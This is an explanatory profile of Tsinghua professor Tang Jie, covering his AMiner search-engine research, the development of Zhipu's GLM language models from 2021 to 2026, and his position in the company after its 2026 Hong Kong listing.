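# Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu: the GLM models and his views on AI risk

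## From a Tsinghua laboratory to Zhipu, 2006 to 2019

Tang Jie is a Chinese computer scientist, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the chief scientist of Zhipu, which he helped found in 2019. The company, which trades abroad as Z.ai, makes the GLM series of language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Tang leads the research behind the series. Anyone can download many of the models, which are among the strongest made in China. In late June 2026, GLM-5.2 placed second in the world for front-end web development on Code Arena, a public ranking of how well models write code, behind Claude Fable 5 from the American company Anthropic, according to Caixin Global. Tang is trying to build AI systems more capable than people and has spoken publicly about their risks.

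### Training and posts

Tang received his doctorate in computer science from Tsinghua in 2006, and his thesis won a university prize, according to Tsinghua's staff page *Jie Tang*. He joined the department the same year, according to a second Tsinghua page, *Tang Jie*. His laboratory was then, and still is, the department's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG). Knowledge engineering roughly means putting loose information into a form that a computer can search and reason over.

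For most of the next fifteen years he studied data mining, social networks and the semantic web, and held visiting posts at the University of Illinois, Leuven and two universities in Hong Kong. China's national science foundation gave him its award for excellent young scholars in 2012 and the more senior one for distinguished young scholars in 2018. Around 2020 Tsinghua University described him as associate chair of the department. By 2021 he was also vice director of academics at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute important to the first large models. Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Takes First Step Toward IPO With Pre-Listing Tutoring* lists him as director of Tsinghua's Foundation Model Research Center as of April 2025.

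The University of Southampton's *Professor Jie Tang* also lists him as a professor of computer science there, with a biography that matches his KEG homepage almost word for word apart from the employer. Another version of the Southampton profile invites applications from PhD students. Neither version gives a start date or specifies whether the post is full-time, visiting or honorary, and Tang's homepage, *Jie Tang (Tang, Jie) 唐 杰*, opens with only the Tsinghua chair. The listing is probably genuine, but it has too little detail to show that he has a second career there.

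### How AMiner works

Tang made his name with AMiner, a search engine that takes a topic and returns the researchers, papers and conferences that match it. His group put it online in 2006 as ArnetMiner. It drew about 1,500 users a month in its early days, according to Tang, Zhang and colleagues' *ArnetMiner: An Expertise Oriented Search System for Web Community*. After two years it held 448,470 researcher profiles and 981,599 publications, as Tang, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Extraction and Mining of an Academic Social Network* (2008). The staff page at Tsinghua University later listed more than 130 million profiles and 200 million papers.

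AMiner is built on a knowledge graph, a store of facts recorded as links between named things. It links people to the papers they wrote and the universities where they work, and papers to the conferences where they appeared. Digital libraries such as DBLP already had the papers but lacked good information about the people. *ArnetMiner: Extraction and Mining of Academic Social Networks* (2008), by Tang, Zhang and colleagues, describes how to get it.

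They started with the researchers' own web pages. Given a name, the system searches the web, and a classifier picks out the person's homepage or, failing that, a page that introduces them. Software then splits the page into tokens (words, dates, email addresses, images) and assigns each token its possible labels, such as "position" or "affiliation". Because the labels depend on one another, a statistical model called a conditional random field chooses the most probable sequence of labels for the whole page at once. In about one case in seven, finding one property required the value of another.

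To test this, seven people labelled 898 pages by hand. The method averaged 83.37% on F1, a score that combines precision (how many of the system's answers are right) with recall (how many of the right answers it finds). A classifier that handled each property separately averaged 73.57%, and an older rule-learning tool 53.44%. When the group removed the features that tie neighbouring labels together, the method's score fell by 11.28 points, to slightly below that of the separate classifier, so its whole lead over that classifier came from the joint labelling.

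The next problem was telling apart researchers who share a name. The paper gives the example of two publications, one by David Mitchell and Andrew Mark and the other by David Mitchell and Fernando Mulford. If Mark and Mulford also wrote something together, the two Mitchells are more likely to be the same person.

Tang and colleagues turned hunches of this sort into weights. A shared co-author counts 0.7, a citation from one paper to the other 0.3, the same conference or journal 0.2, and a correction from a user 1.0. An indirect co-author link counts 0.7 to the power of the number of steps, so the two-step link through Mark and Mulford counts 0.49. The system then gives each paper to the candidate with the lowest cost:

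cost of giving paper *i* to person *h* = D(*i*, *h*) + Σ D(*i*, *j*) × w(*i*, *j*)

D(*i*, *h*) is the distance between the words of the paper and the average of the papers that person *h* already has. The sum runs over the related papers *j* that currently belong to somebody else, and w(*i*, *j*) adds up the weights of their links to paper *i*. (The printed formula omits "that belong to somebody else". Without that condition, though, the sum would be the same for every candidate and could not affect the choice, and models of this family normally charge only for related items that end up apart.)

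For example, suppose there are two David Mitchells, A and B, and the paper with Mulford already belongs to A. Suppose the paper with Mark lies at distance 0.5 from A's work, 0.3 from B's, and 0.8 from the Mulford paper. On vocabulary alone, the Mark paper would go to B. But that would separate two linked papers, which adds a penalty of 0.8 × 0.49, or about 0.39, and brings B's total to 0.69. A's total stays at 0.5, so the program assigns the paper to A. The program goes through all the papers until none moves, recalculates each person's average and the importance of each word, and starts again.

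On a test set of 14 names, covering 919 papers by 161 people, the group's method averaged an F1 of 91.39%, against 80.64% for a baseline that ignored the links. Without any links, the group's method lost 44.72 points, and co-authorship alone restored more than half of that. Four easy names, which both methods got entirely right, somewhat inflated the average. One of them was Jie Tang, a name with 21 papers and shared by two people. Bin Yu, shared by 12 people, reached only 65.74%. Someone also had to tell the system in advance how many people shared each name, which the group conceded was impractical for a whole library.

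The last part of the design was a model of what everyone works on. In this kind of model, a topic is a list of words with probabilities. The best of the three versions the group tried treats a paper as if it were generated at random. For each word, the model picks one of the paper's authors, then a topic from that author's usual mix, then both a word and a place of publication from that topic. A computer can work backwards from the finished papers to the mixes that would most plausibly have produced them, and so place authors, papers and conferences on one scale. One topic that emerged gave high probability to "language" and "parsing", to the researchers Yuji Matsumoto and Eugene Charniak, and to ACL and COLING, the main conferences on language processing.

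Topics alone were too coarse for search and made the results worse, so the group multiplied the topic score by an ordinary word-matching score. Two faculty members and five graduate students graded the answers to common queries on a subset of 14,134 people, 10,716 papers and 1,434 conferences. The combination scored 71.0% on mean average precision, which is higher when good answers appear near the top, compared with 61.0% for word matching alone. Two rival academic search engines scored 48.3% and 45.0%. The test was small and used the group's own data, and the lead over the rivals deserves less weight than the lead over word matching. In 2020 the paper won the Test of Time award from SIGKDD, the data-mining society at whose conference it had appeared.

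### From knowledge graphs to language models

The word-matching half of that score was already called a "language model". It was a simple model that estimated how probable a word was in a given paper by counting how often it occurred there, adjusting for how common it was in the whole collection. A modern language model also estimates the probabilities of words, but it takes account of the surrounding text, and the models behind chatbots write by choosing one probable token after another. Tokens here are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks.

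A parameter is a number in a model that training adjusts. AMiner's profile extractor used 108,409 features, each with a weight to learn. GLM-130B, the model that made Zhipu known abroad, has 130 billion parameters, more than a million times as many. In pre-training, the long first stage, such a model predicts hidden tokens in an enormous body of text, and training adjusts its parameters slightly after each guess. Nobody has to label the text, which is the main practical difference from AMiner, where seven people had to mark up pages before the extractor could learn anything. Shorter rounds of training then adapt the general model for a specific use, such as a chatbot.

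"Weights" is another word for parameters, and a model has open weights if its makers publish them. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, study it or train it further, and the makers cannot take it back. A company can also keep the weights private and sell access through its own servers. Zhipu has done both. Tang's *ChatGLM*, the slides for a 2023 talk, offers GLM-130B and a small chat model for download, while the large chat model was available only as a paid service.

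A shortage of Chinese data helped lead Tang's group to language models. In 2013 the group built XLORE, a knowledge graph that linked Chinese and English entries from Wikipedia and two Chinese encyclopedias. According to Tang in Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*, XLORE later helped to train Wu Dao, the very large model whose development he led at the Beijing Academy in 2021. At the time, he hoped the next generation of tools would combine pre-trained language models with large knowledge graphs and logical reasoning.

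There was a reason to want both a knowledge graph and a language model. A knowledge graph holds each fact as a separate entry that somebody can look up, correct or trace to its source, while a language model spreads what it has learned across its parameters. The 2023 slides list the resulting weaknesses of GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI released in 2020: it was weak on obscure facts, it had no information from after its training data ended, and it gave no references. Tang's fifteen years of work on a database of scholars probably made him alert to these problems.

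### The founding of Zhipu

Zhipu came out of Tsinghua's computer science department in June 2019. Its legal English name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, suggests that its founders then knew knowledge graphs best. Tang's staff page from about that year lists his current work as the study of networks, the academic knowledge graph and AI for online courses, and does not mention language models.

Later accounts tend to simplify this history. In the summary of its draft listing document, Zhipu AI states that it began with "the bold idea of pursuing innovation toward artificial general intelligence", meaning AI with the general abilities of a person. The 2021 feature from Tsinghua University says Tang and his team created the start-up to develop uses for Wu Dao, although the company was almost two years older than the model. The founders may well have had the larger ambition from the start. However,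 TechNode's *Alibaba-backed Zhipu AI preps IPO, first among China's top six AI unicorns* (2025) dates the work on large language models only to 2020, and Caixin Global traces the company's full commitment to them to the release of GPT-3 in May of that year. So Zhipu got its people, some of its data and its experience of running a large system in public from its work on knowledge graphs, and decided to build large language models later, prompted by work outside the company.

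The founders had worked together for years. Zhang Peng came to KEG in 2005 after a master's degree. Liu Debing, who had a doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, joined Tsinghua as a senior engineer in 2013. According to Caixin Global, Tang is responsible for the technology, chief executive Zhang for turning it into a business, and chairman Liu for raising and managing capital.

Li Juanzi, also of KEG, was on the founding team too, though the press mentions her less. Her contribution is easiest to see in the research, where she co-authored all three of the early ArnetMiner papers. Knowledge Atlas Technology (2026) lists her as a non-executive director of the company.

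## Building the GLM models, 2020 to 2026

In a January 2026 talk, abridged in English in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Tang said his laboratory paused its work on knowledge graphs and graph neural networks in 2019 and moved everyone to large models. Outside accounts date the move to 2020, which fits his staff page from that time better. The group published its own training method, the General Language Model (GLM), in March 2021.

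### How blank infilling works

At the time there were two main ways to pre-train a language model. OpenAI's GPT models predict each token from the ones before it, which suits writing, but they cannot use the words after a gap to fill it. Google's BERT hides some of the tokens in a passage and predicts them from the words on both sides. That suits tasks such as classification, but BERT predicts each hidden token independently of the others and must know in advance how many tokens a gap contains. *GLM* (Du, Qian and colleagues, 2021) combined the two by cutting whole spans out of a text and training the model to write them back one token at a time, using the words on both sides.

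The paper's worked example has six tokens, x1 to x6. With words in place of the symbols, it could be "She left Beijing before the storm". The program removes two spans, "Beijing" (x3) and "the storm" (x5 and x6), and puts a single blank in place of each. It then shuffles the spans, so that here "the storm" comes first, and attaches them to the end of the shortened sentence, each with a start marker in front:

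| Input | She | left | blank | before | blank | start | the | storm | start | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Token to predict | | | | | | the | storm | end | Beijing | end |

Every token has two positions. The first is its place in the shortened sentence. A removed word takes the place of its blank, so "the" and "storm" are both at 5. The second position is a removed word's place within its span, and it is 0 for every other token. One blank can stand for a span of any length, so the positions don't show how many words are missing. The model has to learn to predict an end marker when the span is complete.

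Each word in the shortened sentence can draw on the words before and after it, but not on the removed words. A removed word can draw on the whole shortened sentence and on everything the model has already filled in. So the model predicts "the" from "She left ___ before ___", then "storm" from that and "the", and then "Beijing" from the shortened sentence and "the storm". Shuffling the spans makes the model learn how each depends on the others.

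Training looks for the parameters θ that maximise

E [ Σ log p(s_z(i) | x_corrupt, s_z(1), …, s_z(i−1)) ]

Here x_corrupt is the shortened text, the s are the removed spans, and z is a random ordering of them. The sum runs over the spans, and E is the average over all orderings. The probability of a span is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If A is the shortened sentence, the example contributes log p(the | A) + log p(storm | A, the) + log p(Beijing | A, the storm), plus the terms for the end markers.

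The program removed spans averaging three tokens until at least 15% of the text was gone. In some versions, the group also trained the model to fill a single blank covering between half and all of a document, so that it would learn to write at length.

With the same training data and a similar size, the larger GLM model averaged 77.0 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding, compared with 72.0 for BERT. This gap somewhat overstates the benefit of GLM's training method, because GLM answered the questions as fill-in-the-blank sentences, which resembled its training, while BERT used a standard classifier. GLM led RoBERTa, a better-trained relative of BERT, by only 82.9 to 81.5, although GLM had half as many training steps. Training the model to write long documents as well lowered its average from 77.0 to 75.7.

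Later models moved away from the method in stages. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) still used it for 95% of the training tokens in *GLM-130B*, but in 70% of the sequences the blank covered the end of the text. This is close to what GPT does, except that the model can read the opening in both directions. GLM-4 kept the two-dimensional positions, according to the 2024 report on the series by Tang and his team. GLM-4.5 and the models built on it probably keep the GLM name but not the method, since the pre-training section of the GLM-4.5 Team's *GLM-4.5* (2025) mentions only a related technique, fill-in-the-middle, and only for computer code.

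### WuDao and GLM-130B

The technical reports, ending with the GLM-5 Team's *GLM-5* (2026), give these sizes:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Active for each token | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WuDao 2.0 | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | a small part | – |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 130 billion | all | 400 billion |
| ChatGLM-6B | March 2023 | 6.2 billion | all | about 1 trillion |
| GLM-4 | January 2024 | undisclosed | – | about 10 trillion |
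| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 23 trillion |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion |

WuDao 2.0, the model Tang's team built at the Beijing Academy, had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. But it was a mixture of experts, a model that contains many alternative blocks (480 in this case) and sends each token through only a few of them. GPT-3 was dense, meaning that it used every parameter for every token. The parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how capable WuDao was.

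In December 2021 Tang's laboratory decided to train a dense model in Chinese and English and give it away. The group had trouble finding anyone to pay for the computing. Zhipu eventually lent 96 servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each, and the training ran from 6 May to 3 July 2022. The group chose 130 billion parameters because that was the largest size that would run on one of these servers.

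More than 30 preliminary trials failed. In a typical failure, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, suddenly shot up and training collapsed. One cause was the 16-bit number format the group used for most values to save time and memory. The scores that determine how much one token draws on another exceeded its range. The group fixed this by calculating that step in 32 bits. Another trial went wrong for a week because a programming error had matched the inputs with the wrong answers.

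A subtler problem lay in the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Early in training its gradients, the signals that tell the program how to adjust the parameters, were often orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers, and a jump in the gradients usually came a few steps before a collapse. The group's remedy was to replace each embedding with

α × embedding + (1 − α) × a frozen copy of the embedding

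The two terms add up to the original embedding, so the model's predictions stay the same, but training adjusts the layer only through the first term. With α at 0.1, the layer receives a tenth of the usual adjustment, which removed most of the spikes. The final run had three more, all late, which the group stopped by shrinking the gradient further.

The group then compressed the model by rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 4, which leaves 16 possible levels. This cut the memory it needed to 70 gigabytes, so it could run on four high-end gaming cards. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, rose from 44.75% to 44.80%, while its accuracy in predicting the last word of a passage fell from 80.21% to 79.47%. The same rounding failed on BLOOM, an open model of similar size. The group found that BLOOM's parameters were spread over a wider range in some layers, so the 16 levels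 were further apart and the rounding lost more detail.

GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, only slightly below GLM-130B. On a set of 24 unusual tasks, GLM-130B led by 13.31 to 4.35 with no examples in the prompt, but by only 15.12 to 13.18 with three. Part of the larger lead probably came from the 5% of GLM-130B's training that used instructions for other tasks. Still, by November 2022 an outside comparison, HELM, had found GLM-130B level with GPT-3, and anyone could download GLM-130B.

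Tang has since exaggerated how early GLM-130B came. In a letter to staff of 11 July 2026, printed by the Chinese technology outlet 36氪 in *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026), he put it a full year and a half before ChatGPT took off. But the report he signed in 2024 dates its release to August 2022, less than four months before ChatGPT came out on 30 November. The decision to build GLM-130B was itself made less than a year before ChatGPT's release. WuDao 2.0 did come out almost exactly a year and a half before ChatGPT, and Tang may have confused the two models, since he describes the work of 2021 and 2022 as a single effort in the same sentence.

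### From chat to coding

The release of ChatGPT prompted the group to turn its model into a chatbot. At first the developers wrote most of the example questions and answers themselves. Annotators later scored the model's replies for qualities such as accuracy and safety. On 14 March 2023 Zhipu put ChatGLM-130B online and released the weights of ChatGLM-6B, which was small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card. Tang and his co-authors wrote that the small model drew far more attention than the team had expected.

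It could hold a conversation, but it scored only 25.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which random guessing gets 25%, and 1.5% on a test of primary-school mathematics. Its successor of June 2024, GLM-4-9B, scored 74.7% and 84.0% on the same tests. The newer model was 50% larger and was trained on about ten times as much text. The team attributed much of the progress across the series to the quality and variety of its training data, but had not found a general principle for choosing that data.

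The May 2024 version of the full GLM-4, which Zhipu sold access to on its own servers, scored 83.3% on MMLU. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Zhipu was by then roughly a year behind OpenAI on such tests and was taking the same approach.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. Tang described his reaction at the same January 2026 event, which Zhipu co-hosted. According to *智谱创始人唐杰谈DeepSeek* (2026), by Sina's technology desk (新浪科技), he had concluded that even if Zhipu did everything well, its chatbot would end up about as good as DeepSeek's, perhaps with more personality. He thought that chat was nearly exhausted as a research direction, that the remaining work was mostly engineering, and that the next step was for people to use AI to get something done.

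He saw two ways to do that, according to ChinaTalk. One was programming and agents, models that use tools and carry out a task over many steps. The other was AI that helps with research and writes long reports. Zhipu chose the first, without dropping the second altogether, and decided to combine coding, agents and reasoning in one model.

Zhipu released GLM-4.5 on 28 July 2025. The team first trained separate expert models for reasoning, agent work and general chat, then trained a single model on millions of their answers. GLM-4.5 resolved 64.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software, and came third on the team's average of 12 benchmarks. In a trial where people used the models on 52 programming tasks, it beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 40.4% and lost on 50.0%, according to the *GLM-4.5* report.

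Users soon found the limits. Tang gave the example of a user who asked for a playable version of Plants vs. Zombies and got one full of bugs. In response, Zhipu collected a large number of programming environments and trained the model in them by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the result and rewards whatever works. This is easier for code than for conversation because code can be run and tested, which was a good reason to expect faster progress in coding than in chat.

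Zhipu's focus on coding has succeeded commercially. By March 2026 the annualised revenue of its model platform had reached 1.7 billion yuan, up 60-fold in a year, according to an article by 36氪. 36氪 also cited Anthropic in the article, which likewise concentrated on coding and whose annualised revenue rose from $87 million in January 2024 to more than $47 billion in June 2026. These figures are strong evidence that coding was a good market to enter, but much weaker evidence that chat was finished, since nobody knows what Zhipu would have earned with a better chatbot, and the platform's revenue includes other uses. Tang also gave his account after the choice had succeeded, when it is easy to remember a decision as clearer than it was.

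### The Entity List and the GLM-5 series

In the month of R1's release, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, saying their AI research helped modernise China's military. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company American goods and technology covered by the export rules, including advanced chips. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

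The listing did not stop Zhipu from training larger models. A common rule of thumb counts six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. On that basis, GLM-5 (February 2026) took about one and a half times as much pre-training computation as GLM-4.5 and about 22 times as much as GLM-130B. It is unknown what Zhipu would have trained with free access to American chips. At the January event, Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. The US government had restricted exports of advanced chips to all of China since 2022, so the effect of the listing is hard to isolate.

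Zhipu has prepared for a future with fewer Nvidia chips. The *GLM-5* report describes adapting the model to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's Ascend, with work ranging from low-level code to the software that serves the finished model. Customers can therefore run GLM-5 on Chinese hardware, which is easier than training it there. The group had already got its training code working on Ascend and other Chinese chips in 2022, before it trained GLM-130B on Nvidia chips.

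GLM-5 also reduces computation by using DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a technique from DeepSeek. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Sparse attention uses a small extra component to pick out the earlier tokens that matter and skips the rest, which cuts the computation on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The team added it to an already trained model by training on only 20 billion more tokens, and scores on long texts stayed close to the original model's.

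GLM-5 scored 50 on the Intelligence Index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, up from 42 for its predecessor, GLM-4.7. It was the first open-weights model to reach 50. It improved far less on SWE-rebench, which keeps adding new software bugs so that models cannot have seen them in training. GLM-5 resolved 42.1% and GLM-4.7 41.3%, a difference within the margin of error, while Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 52.9%. With five attempts at each problem, GLM-5 did worse than GLM-4.7, at 50.0% against 56.3%. A month before the release, Tang said that China's gap with the United States "might still be widening", because most American models are closed and open releases give a flattering picture of China's progress.

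GLM-5.2 changed that in June 2026, at least for coding. It placed second in front-end development on Code Arena and was the first Chinese release in the global top three of a major benchmark, according to *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026). *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (TechNode, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 followed in August with a focus on coding, long tasks and cybersecurity.

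The newest model is GLM-5.4, released on 23 November 2026. It can interpret images and take in a million tokens at once, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). It is also Zhipu's first flagship with a Loop Transformer, a design that runs the same group of layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. The Beijing News reporter 罗 (2026) wrote in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* that Zhipu rates it as comparable to models with two to three trillion parameters.

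Subscribers to Zhipu's coding plan got GLM-5.4 at once. Other developers have to wait for a safety assessment before they can connect their own software to it, and Zhipu plans to publish the weights later, the business outlet 第一财经 reported in *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). Its reporter 吕 (2026) wrote in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* that management expected to launch GLM-5.5 in December. That model would have about three trillion parameters, four times as many as the existing base model.

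### Who built the models

Tang's name is on all of the technical reports, but his students did most of the hands-on work. Du Zhengxiao, then at Tsinghua, and Qian Yujie, at MIT, were equal first authors on the 2021 paper. Tang was one of its two corresponding authors, usually the senior people who supervise the research. The other was Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot AI, now one of Zhipu's main rivals.

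The GLM-130B paper gives the most detailed division of labour. It names Zeng Aohan and Liu Xiao as student leaders. Zeng worked on the code, training stability, the training run and compression, while Du helped write the code and design the model. The paper lists Tang as project leader, one of six technical advisers and one of three people who wrote the main text, but does not list him under data, code or training.

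The former students have since taken over the technical leadership. Zeng is listed first among the technical leads of both GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. Du was a core contributor to GLM-4.5 and is a technical lead of GLM-5. Tang is listed first among the advisers to both models. Leads and advisers, unlike ordinary contributors, are not listed alphabetically, so their order is probably deliberate.

Du, Zeng and their colleagues therefore deserve most of the credit for the method and the engineering. Tang ran the laboratory, led the early projects and helped decide what to build next. The decision to concentrate on coding may be his most important contribution since GLM-130B, but the contribution lists do not cover such decisions, and the account of how Zhipu reached it is his own.

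## The 2026 stock market listing and Tang's formal position

Tang is not among the nine directors, one supervisor and three senior managers named in Zhipu's listing prospectus of 30 December 2025. He appears there as a founder and as one of the controlling shareholders, who have agreed to vote together and held about 33.03% of the shares before the offering.

### The offering

Zhipu's shares began trading on the Hong Kong exchange on 8 January 2026 under the short name Knowledge Atlas, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices* (2026). Zhipu sold 37,419,500 new shares at HK$116.20 each. The sale raised over HK$4.3 billion (about US$560 million) and valued the company at about HK$51 billion, according to *Knowledge Atlas Technology global offering and HK listing* (2026) by Baker McKenzie, the law firm that advised the underwriters.

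Zhipu listed under rules for technology companies that cannot pass the exchange's ordinary financial tests. In 2024 it had revenue of 312 million yuan and lost 2.96 billion. In the first half of 2025 it spent 327 million yuan of cash a month. The company estimated that at that rate, the funds it had in October 2025 would last 27 months, or 39 months with the proceeds of the offering.

Before the listing, Zhipu had raised about 8.36 billion yuan in eight rounds of private investment. Those investors had special rights, including the right to nominate directors, but these rights ended with the listing. Shareholders now elect the board at their meetings, so it matters which of them vote together.

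### How the concert party agreement works

Tang signed the agreement, dated 5 April 2023, with Liu Debing, Zhang Peng, Li Juanzi, another founder named Xu Bin, and three partnerships that Liu controls. They agreed to act together as shareholders for as long as any of them holds shares. Hong Kong law therefore treats each of them as having an interest in the shares of all the others, which is how Tang became a controlling shareholder with a 6.66% stake of his own.

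Two of the partnerships hold shares for employees. The larger has 426 current and former staff as limited partners, who receive the financial benefit but have no say in how the partnership votes. Liu decides that as general partner, the one who manages the partnership. The votes divide as follows:

| Holder | Before the offering | After the offering | After the July 2026 share sale |
|---|---|---|---|
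| Liu Debing and his three partnerships | 25.23% | 23.09% | 21.83% |
| Tang Jie | 6.66% | 6.10% | 5.76% |
| Li Juanzi | 0.84% | 0.76% | 0.72% |
| Xu Bin | 0.20% | 0.18% | 0.17% |
| Zhang Peng | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Whole group | 33.03% | 30.22% | 28.57% |

The group holds 133,044,230 shares in every column, and only the company's total has grown. The last column assumes the group has bought no more. It could not have sold any, because existing shareholders may not sell for a year after the listing.

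Under Chinese company law, electing a director takes more than half of the votes at the meeting, and a major decision, such as changing the company's articles, takes two-thirds. The group has 28.57% of all votes, so it can block a major decision if turnout is below 85.7% and elect a director on its own if turnout is below 57.1%. Tang alone could block a major decision only if turnout were below 17.3%. The largest outside investor, the venture capital firm Legend Capital, had 6.16% after the offering, so the group would be hard to outvote.

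However, the agreement also binds Tang. Liu controls about 76% of the group's votes and Tang about 20%, so if the members settled a disagreement by counting shares, Liu would win even if everyone else opposed him. Tang's influence within the group therefore has to come mainly from his standing with the other founders and his command of the research.

Some evidence suggests that investors thought Tang's commitment was important. Between September 2024 and March 2025, four investors agreed to buy 830 million yuan of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The parties to those agreements were the investor, the company, Liu and Tang, but not Zhang, the chief executive. But Liu was the only founder who was a party to the underwriting agreement for the Hong Kong public offering.

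### Tang's own stake

Tang held 21.97% of Zhipu when it was founded in June 2019, second to the 49.38% held by Liu's main partnership. Outside investment has since greatly reduced both stakes. Tang's 26,835,330 shares are still the largest holding in any individual's own name, but Liu has a larger financial interest through the partnerships. It was roughly 14% before the offering, about twice Tang's.

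Tang's shares were worth HK$3.1 billion at the offer price. At the HK$1,588 that investors paid for each new share in July 2026, they were worth HK$42.6 billion, or about US$5.5 billion. He cannot sell them before 8 January 2027. They are also unlisted, so he would have to file with the Chinese securities regulator and convert them before selling them on the Hong Kong exchange. His holding gives him a very large financial interest in Zhipu's success, which is relevant to his statements about the future of AI and the merits of open models.

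### Who is the chief scientist?

Tang is called chief scientist in press reports and at Zhipu's own events, but the prospectus gives that title to Zhang Bo, a much older Tsinghua professor and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It does so in its account of the company's scientific talent, in a list of the partners in Liu's main partnership, where Zhang Bo holds 2.65%, and in a note on whose shares are locked up after the listing.

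The passage on talent introduces Zhang Bo as one of the company's academic advisers, known for his work on AI theory, pattern recognition and robotics. A few sentences later, it names Tang as one of the leading scientists who worked with KEG on the GLM framework. The table of people whose shares are locked up includes the offices held by Liu and Zhang Peng but describes Tang only as "co-founder". It lists Du Zhengxiao, the former student who was joint first author of the GLM paper, as a core research employee.

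Zhang Bo was formally the chief scientist at the end of 2025, but Tang does the work that the title suggests. According to Caixin Global, Tang is responsible for the company's technology. He also heads the list of advisers on the GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 reports. Zhang Bo's post is probably mostly advisory or honorary. Neither Hong Kong's listing rules nor Chinese company law gives the title any particular powers, which makes the difference less important.

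### The board's links to Tang's laboratory

Three of the nine directors are parties to the voting agreement: Zhang Peng, Li Juanzi and Liu, who chairs the board. Li has the closest link to Tang's research. The prospectus describes her as the leader of KEG, and her role as a non-executive director is to advise on research, strategy and business development.

Li also chairs the ESG (environmental, social and governance) and Strategy Committee. Its other members are Liu and Yang Qiang, an independent director who was the founding head of Huawei's Noah's Ark research laboratory. The committee oversees the company's operations, reviews its strategy and advises on large investments, financing and ESG risks, but the full board makes the decisions. Li sits on the audit committee too, and on the nomination committee, which helps to choose future directors.

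Li is senior to Tang in the laboratory's formal structure and has her own shares and legal duties, so it would be a mistake to treat her as his representative. Still, she has been his close colleague for some twenty years and leads the committee that reviews strategy, so he hardly needs a seat of his own to be heard there. His university post doesn't by itself explain why he has no seat, because Li is a Tsinghua professor too.

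The other executive director is Zhang Xiaohan, who represents the employees and has managed Zhipu's data labelling and its Qingyan chatbot. Li Jiaqing is the president of Legend Capital and Wang Meng comes from Ant Group, both of which are investors in Zhipu. The remaining independent directors are Xie Deren, an accounting professor at Tsinghua, and Tang Ying, a former management consultant. Even if Zhang Xiaohan always voted with the three founders, the four of them would have only four of the nine votes.

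The same nine people made up the board on 18 March 2026, according to Zhipu AI. The only supervisor, a 25-year-old law graduate whose job was to monitor the directors and managers, was due to step down when the company listed, and the company planned not to replace him.

### What directors owe and Tang does not

Directors owe the company duties of loyalty and care. They must put its interests before their own and abstain from board votes in which they have a conflict of interest. They are also responsible for what the company publishes. In Zhipu AI's announcement of 19 December 2025, for example, the directors accepted responsibility for the announcement's accuracy, both as a board and individually.

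Zhipu's shareholders can vote a director out. The company must disclose each director's pay, career and recent directorships at other listed companies. Directors must report every change in their shareholding in the company, whereas a large shareholder who is not a director generally reports only when the holding crosses a whole percentage point. Chinese law also bars directors and senior managers from selling more than a quarter of their shares in a year.

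These rules do not apply to Tang as a founder and shareholder. If he made a poor decision about which model to build next, investors could replace the directors who allowed it but could not vote on him directly. Zhipu also does not have to publish what it pays him.

The exchange's rules bar Tang, as a founder, from selling his shares for a year, and he had to confirm before the listing that he had no interest in a competing business. China's Company Law, as revised in December 2023, also extends the duties of loyalty and care to a controlling shareholder who is not a director but in practice runs the company's affairs. A controlling shareholder who instructs a director to harm the company shares liability for the damage. It is debatable whether these provisions cover Tang, who owns about 6% and directs research, not the whole business. His position therefore differs most from a director's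 in disclosure and accountability to shareholders, and perhaps less in legal liability.

### The July share sale and the planned Shanghai listing

On 9 July 2026 Zhipu AI announced a placing, a sale of new shares directly to selected investors. Four days later it completed the sale of 19,780,000 shares for HK$31.4 billion, about seven times what it had raised in its January offering. The figures come from Lei Diwang's *Zhipu completes HKD 31.4 billion placement for Tang Jie* (2026), whose English title is mistranslated and wrongly suggests that Tang, rather than the company, received the money.

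Tang held no office, but he spoke for Zhipu on both occasions, writing to the staff on the day of the listing and again on 11 July, two days before the placing closed. The headline in Lei Diwang also quotes him as arguing that Zhipu needs "to break through upwards" while the industry hurries to make money. At many companies the chairman or chief executive would write such letters, so they are better evidence of Tang's standing inside Zhipu than his title is.

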